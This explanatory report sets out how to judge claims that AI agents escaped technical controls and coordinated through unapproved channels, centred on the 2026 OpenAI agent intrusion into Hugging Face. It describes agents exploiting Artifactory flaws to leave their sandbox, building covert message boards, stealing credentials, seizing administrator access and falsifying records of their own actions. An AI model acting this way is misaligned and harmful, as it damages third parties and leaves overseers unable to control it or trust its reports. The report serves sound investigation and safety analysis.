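# Judging claims that AI agents circumvented technical controls and coordinated through unapproved channels: what a warning-shot incident in 2026 must show

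## What the claim says and what each part requires

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that takes actions on a computer to complete a task. It runs commands and reads and writes files until it finishes or uses up its budget. Developers confine agents during testing because a model that is good at finding security flaws can do harm if it reaches other people's systems. The claim is that agents got past barriers built to confine them, worked together through a means of communication that nobody had given them for that purpose, and then did serious things that no person had told them to do.

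In the main case, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment, organised themselves on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and drew the same three-part conclusion from it.

### The vocabulary

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A developer turns the model into an agent by connecting its output to tools, so that a computer executes the commands it writes. One model can run as thousands of agents at once. They all have the same learned tendencies, but each has its own task and has access only to its own work unless something connects them.

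An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. The isolation is a technical control, meaning a barrier built into the system, such as a blocked network connection or an account with few permissions. An instruction to the agent is not a technical control. An agent told not to use the internet can disobey just by opening a web page if nothing blocks the connection, whereas a network block would force it to find a way through. Circumvention means getting past a technical control that was in force, by a route its designers did not intend.

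Much of the evidence comes from transcripts, the stored records of what an agent did, what its tools returned and how it reasoned. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model produces before it acts. It is the closest thing investigators have to a record of motive, though a model may act on considerations that never appear in it.

Developers shape agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scorer (often an automated program) grades each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make whatever scored well more frequent. This process can also reinforce reward hacking, which is obtaining a passing score or training reward without doing the task as intended. In an old example that OpenAI recalls, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

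Unlike reward hacking, scheming requires secrecy, because a scheming model covertly pursues its own goals while deceiving the people in charge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith described an especially worrying form of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while planning to seek power once it is in use. Carlsmith added that this takes a fairly sophisticated system, with some understanding of itself, of humans and of the difference between a test and real use.

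### Three statements in one

The claim joins three statements, and each can be true while the other two are false:

- Circumvention: agents got past a technical control.
- Coordination: agents worked together through an unapproved channel, meaning any way of exchanging information that their developer did not provide or permit for that purpose.
- Undirected action: agents did something consequential that no human directed.

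In real cases, some parts of the claim can be true without the others. In May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI were already leaving one another notes in a shared software store. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did this without breaking in, using login credentials the company had issued to them and exploiting no flaw. A lone agent can also escape a sandbox, and an agent can wreck a stranger's server because its operator explicitly ordered it to.

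Each statement also comes in different strengths, and a report of an incident should make clear which one it asserts.

| Statement | Attempted | Succeeded | Succeeded knowingly | Records that would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | An agent tries a way past the barrier, and the barrier holds | The agent reaches what the barrier should have kept from it | Its reasoning before the act identifies the barrier as a barrier | The control's settings at that hour, network logs kept outside the sandbox, the transcript |
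| Coordination | An agent leaves a message for others, and none acts on it | Another agent reads the message and changes what it does | Reasoning on both sides treats the exchange as contact with other agents outside the permitted means | The stored messages, plus the transcripts of writer and reader, matched to each other |
| Undirected action | An agent starts on something outside its task and fails | The outside effect occurs | Its reasoning recognises that the act goes beyond what anyone asked for | All prompts and instructions, a log of what staff did during the run, the affected party's own records |

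"Knowingly" is the hardest part to establish because the evidence for it comes almost entirely from the chain of thought. OpenAI published a passage in which one of the July agents, during the attack on Hugging Face, reasoned that this was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Without similar reasoning written before the act, an investigator should report only that the agents succeeded.

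The lowest grade, a failed attempt, still matters because it is fairly good evidence of what the agent is inclined to do, though poor evidence of what it can do.

### Can, tends to, intends to

One well-documented success is enough to show that an agent can do something. To estimate a model's maximal ability, OpenAI runs its security tests without the filters that keep the model from pursuing high-risk hacking in public products.

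Propensity is how readily a model behaves in a given way. To establish it, an investigator needs the rate of the behaviour across a known number of runs, and needs to know what the tasks were and which safeguards were on. An incident supplies the number of runs that showed the behaviour, but often not the total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside inquiry into the July case, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The inquiry's agreed scope, however, left out whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

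Showing intent requires further evidence. For practical purposes, an agent's intent is the goal that best predicts what it would do if its circumstances changed, and the word need not imply consciousness. An agent that breaks out to get a passing score has no reason to do so when it can pass honestly, while an agent with goals of its own might still have a reason. The two break-outs can look identical in a network log, so the evidence has to come from the chain of thought, behaviour across varied situations, and whom the agent tried to deceive.

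Suppose a company sets forty agents, all copies of one model, to clean up sales spreadsheets, each in a sandbox with no internet access. On Tuesday night the network log records agent 12 fetching a page from a supplier's website. Engineers confirm that the block was on and had worked all week, and the transcript shows the agent looking for a way around it. This evidence establishes that agent 12 knowingly circumvented the block.

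Twenty minutes later agent 31 fetches the same page by the same route. Agent 12 had left a file with the address in a shared folder, but agent 31's transcript has a gap, so nobody can tell whether it opened the file. The two agents are copies of one model and were missing the same figure, so they may have found the route independently. Agent 12 also changed a delivery order on the supplier's site. The analyst who wrote its instructions had ended them with "sort out any gaps with the supplier", so it is debatable whether a human directed the change.

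The events of that night prove that the model can get past this particular block. They don't show how often it would try, or whether the agent had any goal beyond completing the spreadsheet.

### Rival explanations

Before accepting any of the three statements, an investigator has to exclude the duller accounts of the same events:

- Misconfiguration: someone had left the barrier off, or it never covered the route the agents took.
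- Permitted use: the agents used access, or a means of communication, that the developer had given them for the purpose.
- Independent convergence: copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks, had the same idea without exchanging anything.
- Human direction: a person asked for the action, in the instructions or during the run.
- Belief in a simulation: the agents took the real systems they entered for part of the exercise.
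- Faulty records: logs or transcripts have gaps, or someone, possibly the agents, altered them.
- Faulty analysis: the records are sound, and the people or AI tools reading them got them wrong.

Some of these would make a statement false, and others would only weaken it. If the barrier was off, the agents did not circumvent it. If the agents believed they were in a simulation, they still broke in, but the claim that they did so knowingly or with bad intent is harder to support.

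The last two items were both real problems in the July case. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though every instance they found was a small test. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

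Human direction is easy to confuse with human responsibility. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, objected in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that humans, not the AI, had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to keep running after the warning signs appeared. That is a fair point about blame, but it is compatible with the claim, because people can be responsible for the conditions in which agents did something those people didn't ask for.

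### What a warning shot is

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that gives credible evidence of a larger danger. Writers on AI safety have used the phrase since at least 2020, and much of their disagreement is about whether it refers to the evidence or to its effect on people.

*What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defined a warning shot by its effect, as an event that made a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. An edit to the post set the threshold at more than half of the current sceptics changing their minds. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. Kokotajlo thought such cases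 unlikely because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and those few would probably realise this and wait. One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about pandemics by the 50% standard, and expected many lesser failures first, such as AI employees embezzling funds.

The same disagreement appeared in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. One participant had assumed that a warning shot would have to involve someone dying or millions of dollars disappearing, because the point was to wake people up. Another asked only whether an event could "create consensus amongst experts", and thought that problems caught in training could do that. One side also argued that if deceptive AI systems share the same goals and can coordinate, they can all wait for the best moment and act at once, so no small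 failure would come first. The other side answered that a system may be deceptive without being able to hide it.

Carlsmith defined warning shots as cases in which people see and correct misaligned power-seeking (trying to gain resources or control when the developers never intended it) in comparatively weak systems. Carlsmith's examples were lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating reward channels. Carlsmith wanted such events to happen early, while systems are easier to control, but doubted that they would be enough. A model penalised for lying may learn only to avoid the lies that people detect. More capable systems can better predict which behaviour people will catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some developers will also carry on regardless of the warnings they see.

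Others require a disaster. Yadav and Pablo's *Warning shot*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the phrase for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by raising concern about later catastrophes. It calls any event that raises concern, catastrophic or not, a "warning sign". AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) noted that writers use all these terms inconsistently, and collected precedents from other technologies. The harm an event does and the reaction to it are only loosely connected. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did harm too small to measure, yet it reinforced a tightening of regulation already under way, and no new plant began construction in the United States for decades. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but policy on risky virus research did not change significantly.

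In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern took the sceptical view that people infer, rather than observe, that an event is a warning shot. Since nothing terrible happened this time, one person may see a warning where another sees an easily patched bug. The definition is circular because people promise to believe in a risk once an event has convinced them of it.

One solution is to decide in advance what would count as a convincing warning shot, as a commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposed. Carlsmith's list partly does this, since it predates the July case by five years. Another commenter argued that a convincing case must show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment, as when developers catch a model secretly copying itself out of their systems. By that standard, a model that occasionally writes insecure code would not qualify.

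Even a clear case might change few minds. The post's discussion cites a forecasting study by Tetlock in which sceptics put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They expected to raise that estimate to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributed such inertia partly to the fact that the signs so far had come from contrived laboratory scenarios in which the AI was perhaps only playing a role.

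*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) gives the fullest list of conditions for a warning shot. The event has to be likely to occur, and to come early enough for a response. People have to feel it, within a short time, and find it surprising. They have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development because of it, and someone has to have a policy ready. Most of these conditions concern the audience. The attribution condition explicitly requires only that people perceive AI as responsible, whether or not it was. A false report could meet every condition, so an investigator has to establish what the agents did before asking how the public reacted.

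## What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face from May to July 2026

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and the METR and Redwood investigators have all published accounts of the July case. Hugging Face published the first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report and the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues both came out on 26 August.

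| Account | Published | Period covered | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, disclosure | 16 July | The intrusion | More than 17,000 events in the attacker's action log |
| OpenAI, public statement | 21 July, with updates on 28 and 29 July | The July tests and the intrusion | Preliminary internal findings |
| Hugging Face, technical timeline | 27 July | 9 to 13 July | Agent actions that the company recovered from logs |
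| OpenAI, technical report | 26 August | 20 April to 20 July, and the containment afterwards | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Wijk and colleagues | 26 August | Mainly 7 to 13 July | Transcripts and message-board contents that OpenAI supplied |

A reader can check one account against another only for the week of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their scope did not include confirming it. For the events of May and June, and those of 19 July, the evidence is almost entirely OpenAI's own account, although the company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Much of what OpenAI reported about those weeks is embarrassing to the company, which counts in the account's favour.

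All times here are in UTC.

### Notes in a shared software store, April to June

The message board began in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. OpenAI hosted its own copy so that agents without internet access could install packages. Many agents shared this copy, which had its own internet connection for fetching packages.

The earliest file OpenAI has confirmed an agent left there dates from 20 April 2026. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution for an extended period. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file behind.

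On 12 May, an agent wrote the first note. It needed a missing protein database file, reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In reasoning that OpenAI published, the agent had little confidence in the idea of leaving a note for others, adding "but likely no".

Other agents were also probing Artifactory, and on 13 May some of them began finding such notes. They added their own, using the shared login OpenAI had issued to them. On the same day, two months before the break-in, an agent that needed the same protein file but had permitted internet access searched Hugging Face for it and tried a Hugging Face user's access token that was already exposed online.

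By 26 May agents had reached the internet from environments that OpenAI meant to keep offline. They exploited a flaw in Artifactory and relied partly on information from the board. OpenAI timed the first success at 18:24. Its table of events is slightly inconsistent about how much access this gave them. It describes the 26 May access as reaching arbitrary outside hosts, but lists 4 June as the first request to an arbitrary destination. A cautious reading is that the agents had some unintended access from 26 May and general access by 4 June.

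That same evening, agents in a different workload, where browsing was permitted, found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used such tokens to create a repository on the platform and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but it is the earliest confirmed case of these agents writing a file to an outside platform. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the disallowed internet access.

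On 17 June agents held their first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of Artifactory.

### Administrator access and an outage, 26 June to 7 July

On 26 June, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. They used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator's credentials, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI let the test continue. By 29 June the agents were running their own commands on the service. OpenAI chose 26 June as the start of the period Wijk and colleagues examined because, it told them, that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory. Checking that claim was outside the scope of their inquiry.

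The volume of agent activity then brought the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, a rebuilt copy came online at 01:16 on 6 July, though the company's shorter summary lists the rebuild under 8 July. OpenAI blocked the flaw, stopped giving new workloads the shared login and reported the problem to JFrog. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

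On 6 July agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed each time. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### A new message board and exposed credentials, 8 to 10 July

The repairs kept agents off the internet for less than two days. At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project.

Later that day, agents found another way to leave messages in Artifactory. OpenAI timed the first message on the rebuilt service at 16:01. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the main message board started that evening, about five hours after agents had started another board that was used much less. OpenAI's entry probably refers to the earlier board, in which case the two accounts agree. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the main board.

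After this point, most of the serious activity came from agents running what OpenAI calls an internal-only research model, built for persistence and for teamwork among agents. OpenAI had trained it while the first board was in use.

On 9 July the agents gained several footholds. One was at Modal, a cloud computing company, where a customer was running an application for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. The application required no login. Agents were running code in it by 08:30, and later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also found a leaked login for a user's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and stored tools and stolen credentials in it. Two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. When the second tried to reach the internet from that machine, OpenAI's network controls blocked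 the connection, and the agent got past them by exploiting Artifactory.

OpenAI's August report corrects the company's first account of that last sequence. In July, OpenAI said the models exploited the package software and then moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August report, the machine they took over had no internet access, and they reached the internet through Artifactory.

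On the morning of 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counted 14 credentials, all belonging to users and all with write access to the platform. Their owners or someone else had exposed them, so the agents had not yet breached Hugging Face itself. Wijk and colleagues recorded the same discovery from the transcripts and found that agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. OpenAI told them it had not seen any agent succeed in creating an account.

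### The intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face uses machines called workers to process the datasets that users upload. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in this processing on a production worker, one that serves the live platform. The worker returned internal configuration that included credentials, which were on the message board by 05:04. At that point the agents could read from the worker but had not run any commands on it.

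OpenAI says they ran the first one at 16:07. Wijk and colleagues also put this step in the afternoon and credited it to an agent that called itself JAN183411. An excerpt of agent reasoning in OpenAI's summary gives 17:24 for what looks like the same step. It may describe a later success by another agent, or a clock may have been wrong. The difference matters little, but an investigator who needs to show that one agent copied another would have to resolve it.

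During the evening the agents spread to more workers and took full control of at least one production node, a machine that runs such workers. They also collected keys to Hugging Face's source code and private network. Around midnight they gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster, a group of machines managed as one. Early on 12 July they started their own workloads in two connected clusters, and one of these workloads had deep access to the machine it ran on. According to OpenAI, the agents went from the first worker to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

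For the rest of 12 July, the agents gathered more credentials from workers in four cloud regions and downloaded private test material, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. That night they connected a machine they controlled to Hugging Face's private network, and at 00:50 on 13 July they downloaded source code through it. They later changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to alter its code. The proposed change never entered the main code or any release.

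Wijk and colleagues described the attack as winding down from 12 July, because a large share of the agents' runs ended together early that day, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. They do not know why the runs ended. But according to OpenAI's chronology, the source code left Hugging Face almost a day later. Message board traffic is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the remaining agents were still doing.

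Hugging Face's dates are consistent with OpenAI's. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, begins at 02:28 on 9 July, two days before OpenAI dates the compromise, because it starts while the agents were still inside a third party's sandbox. In a passage that skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company put the time inside its own infrastructure at "roughly two and a half days" and the last recovered action at 14:14 on 13 July. That action came 2.4 days after the first worker's disclosure in OpenAI's table. Activity in the replay also spikes on the third day, 11 July, when messages on the agents' board peaked in the data that Wijk and colleagues examined. Hugging Face and the investigators worked from different records, so this agreement is good evidence that the main dates are right.

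### The extent of the compromise

OpenAI gave the fullest inventory of what the agents reached at Hugging Face:

- They ran code on 41 production workers and had full control of at least one production node.
- They had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged workload in another.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They took production credentials, including some for databases, cloud accounts, the private network and the company's internal messaging platform.
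- They obtained limited private data and copied some of it into public Hugging Face repositories.

In its detailed narrative, OpenAI described the "administrator-equivalent" access as read-only and for taking inventory, so the agents could see what the cluster contained. The evidence that they could also change things comes from the workloads they created elsewhere.

OpenAI attributed the main chain of the intrusion to the internal research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells with more safeguards, played a smaller part. One repeated an existing exploit against another worker, then tried and failed to read more widely in the cluster. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

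Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the platform. It also verified that its published packages and container images, the bundles from which its software runs, were clean. When it published these findings, it was still assessing whether the agents had touched customer or partner data. Modal said that the agents had taken over one customer's application but had not compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers. At Organization 1, OpenAI found no sign of impact beyond the use of one account. OpenAI also reported no effect on its own customers' data or on how its products worked.

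Most of these assurances depend on the company concerned finding nothing. That is weaker evidence than the positive findings, because a single log entry can prove that an agent read a file, but only complete logs could show that no agent did.

### Activity inside OpenAI up to 19 July

While some agents attacked Hugging Face, others attacked OpenAI's own systems. From 9 July, agents planted an altered copy of a trusted test program in Artifactory, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 13 July, agents exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and took the key it uses to sign credentials. They could then give themselves administrator access.

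The most serious internal breach came on 19 July. Agents running a second unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's then-upcoming Astra, carried out part of it. They found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Agents then gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They also opened public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

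OpenAI stated that this activity did not contribute to the compromise of Hugging Face, but it triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover the whole incident. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Agents gained much of that day's access in the five and a half hours between. At 17:34, agents solved an assigned challenge in the intended way.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal research model.

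### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through automated monitoring that uses language models to sort security signals, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It first connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, through credentials that both companies had found, while following up the previous day's alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. By then, eight days had passed since the last activity at Hugging Face and ten weeks since the first note on the message board.

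OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention a message board. It described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but OpenAI corrected this on 28 July, saying the model was an internal prototype never meant for release. The same update identified the faulty shared software as Artifactory. That day Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that JFrog's release notes listed eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The notes offer some outside support for the claim that the flaws were real and previously unknown.

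The earlier history came out in August. On 5 August, OpenAI gave a talk that had been added late to the programme of the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026) used it to assemble a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and Wijk and colleagues noted that it covered the use of message boards in training since May. The full technical report followed on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted how many earlier signals the company had missed or failed to act on.

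OpenAI updated its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* in September. The company wrote there that it had first understood the case mainly as a security issue, but now attributes the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It still refers readers to the August technical report for an account of the intrusion and ranks the case as the most severe of its kind that it has identified.

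*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported, however, that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about activity by its models and was continuing its review. In an update on 25 September, OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services before the new safeguards were in place. The article also mentions the removal of user images posted to hosting sites. OpenAI's August assurance about customer data therefore covers only the Hugging Face incident, not its agents' other activity online.

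## Obtaining the records and checking that they are complete and genuine

Almost all the records behind that chronology belong to OpenAI, so anyone checking the claim first has to get copies, ideally before engineers repair the damaged systems. They then have to find out what is missing and whether anyone, including the agents, has altered the rest.

### Which records, and who holds them

Hugging Face's logs showed what the attacking agents did but not why, because the agents' reasoning existed only in OpenAI's transcripts. Three days after OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, an outsider quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) wanted to know whether the "top-level agent" knew about the hacking and how it rationalised what it did. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others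 to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

| Record | Holder in the July case | What it can establish | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with reasoning | OpenAI | What an agent saw, tried and gave as its reasons | Resets, early cut-offs, tampering by agents |
| Message board contents | OpenAI, which hosted the service | What agents told one another | A rebuild of the service, or deletion by an agent with administrator rights |
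| Network logs and control settings | OpenAI | Whether a barrier was in force and what crossed it | Routine deletion, wiping of compromised machines |
| Prompts and instructions | OpenAI | What people asked for | Later edits to the test's templates |
| Logs of affected parties | Hugging Face, Modal and others | What happened outside OpenAI | Routine deletion, clean-up by the attacker |
| The model itself | OpenAI | What it would do in other circumstances | Deletion, or restrictions on access |

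Prompts are easy to overlook. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt its researchers used. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, but a company can rewrite them. Wijk and colleagues reported that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. This description is a poor substitute for the full text, because a dispute over what a person asked for can depend on a few words.

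The victim's logs are the best check on the developer, because the developer had no chance to edit them. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had just found. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same storage account at Organization 1. The companies had collected their records separately, and three such matches are very unlikely to be coincidence.

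### Freezing the evidence before the clean-up

Security staff want to wipe a compromised machine quickly, but investigators want a copy of it first. OpenAI handled this well on 5 July when, according to its technical report, responders preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory service before replacing it with a fresh copy that lacked the old messages. This may be why OpenAI could still, in August, date the first note of 12 May to the minute.

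Preserving evidence does not give outsiders access to it, however. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, which they had requested, and no message board contents from 26 June to 6 July. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident happened between those dates.

At 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests, someone deleted workloads and storage volumes that agents had created in an OpenAI cluster. OpenAI's chronology does not identify who did this. If the agents did, they were removing traces of their own work while still running. The agents had also taken credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool by 14:43, so an investigator should check that tool's later records against another source. OpenAI has not reported that anyone altered those records.

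On 20 July responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. This was sensible security, but wiping a machine destroys any records that have not been copied. OpenAI preserved the files in the Organization 1 account before removing them, and responders found the Hugging Face credentials among those files. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same attack.

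The main copy of the message board is also less reliable because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the service. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and they thought it unlikely that anyone had materially changed the board. They could not rule it out for 19 July because they had no transcripts from that day, though a copy made on 13 July would have settled the question.

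### The terms of the outside inquiry

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They were to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them only for testing?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What were the agents' key actions, in order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
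- Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and how far the security compromise extended. The inquiry is therefore evidence about the agents' conduct, while readers still depend on the companies for the extent of the damage. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired the firm to advise them.

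The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000, for the analysis. This looks like a minor conflict of interest, since they used it on the investigation. OpenAI's control over access and publication matters more. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so many of the published passages are paraphrases. OpenAI also removed the size of agents' budgets, details of how often their environments reset, and some context on how it had trained the internal research model.

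The investigators stated in their report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Outsiders cannot check this, but the statement is some evidence because the investigators would damage their own reputations if it were false. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their substantive claims, so a reader can reasonably trust their stated facts more than their choice of emphasis.

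The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could study what it had done but not test it in new situations.

### Measuring how much was missing

The inquiry was supposed to take two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit. Late on the last day, it also gave them the full copy of the message board, which had some 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and together the entries made up over 70,000 messages and files.

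OpenAI had picked these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the flaws the agents had used. Such a search finds more examples of what the searcher already knows about, and it doesn't show how many relevant transcripts it missed.

The investigators solved the second problem by using the message board as an independent list to check the transcripts against. Each message was written by an agent, so complete transcripts should contain the action that wrote any message picked at random. The share of sampled messages with a traceable author estimates how much of the activity the transcripts cover.

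On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators drew 100 random messages, excluding shared files. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three to their authors. OpenAI later searched harder and traced six of the same 15. It also drew a larger sample of 2,000 messages, narrowed it to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those.

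A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit a sample's result, and the range is wide when the sample is small. With three authors found out of 15, it runs from 4% to 48%. If the transcripts covered 48% of the attack messages, a sample of 15 would turn up three authors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The intervals below apply the same method (exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson) to the published counts.

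| Transcripts | Messages sampled | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, investigators' search | 15 about the attack | 3 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| First set, OpenAI's search | The same 15 | 6 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| First set, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 about the attack | About 75 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, author found | 100 of all kinds | 99 | 99% | 94.6% to almost 100% |
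| Final set, exact action found | The same 100 | 93 | 93% | 86% to 97% |

The investigators concluded from their small sample that they had a minority of the attack activity. The sample barely supports this, and it no longer does if OpenAI's count of six successes replaces the original three, because the interval then extends well past half. OpenAI's larger sample makes the conclusion safe. The increase from three to six also shows that a searcher can miss an author that is in the transcripts, an error that no interval accounts for. OpenAI's 25% is probably slightly low for the same reason. As a separate rough check, about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, so 285 transcripts could have covered at most about 40% of them.

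The measurement also seems to have helped the investigators get better data. On 3 August they had sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader records, saying they were willing to continue without them. OpenAI chose to continue without them because assembling everything would have taken substantial extra time. The investigators reported the poor coverage in their draft of 7 August. On 12 August OpenAI sent back its own calculation of the coverage, which was also low, and invited them to return for a fuller set of records.

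OpenAI selected the new set by a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts of 7 to 13 July for the address of the main message board and found 1,196 that contained it, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier set, this made about 1,300 transcripts. An outsider can understand and criticise this rule, and it does not depend on OpenAI's view of which steps belonged to the intrusion.

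This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. They traced six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not identify the author of the last one. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, probably because a message sent by a background script fits two of its categories.) They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, but slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the confidence interval starts just under 95%.

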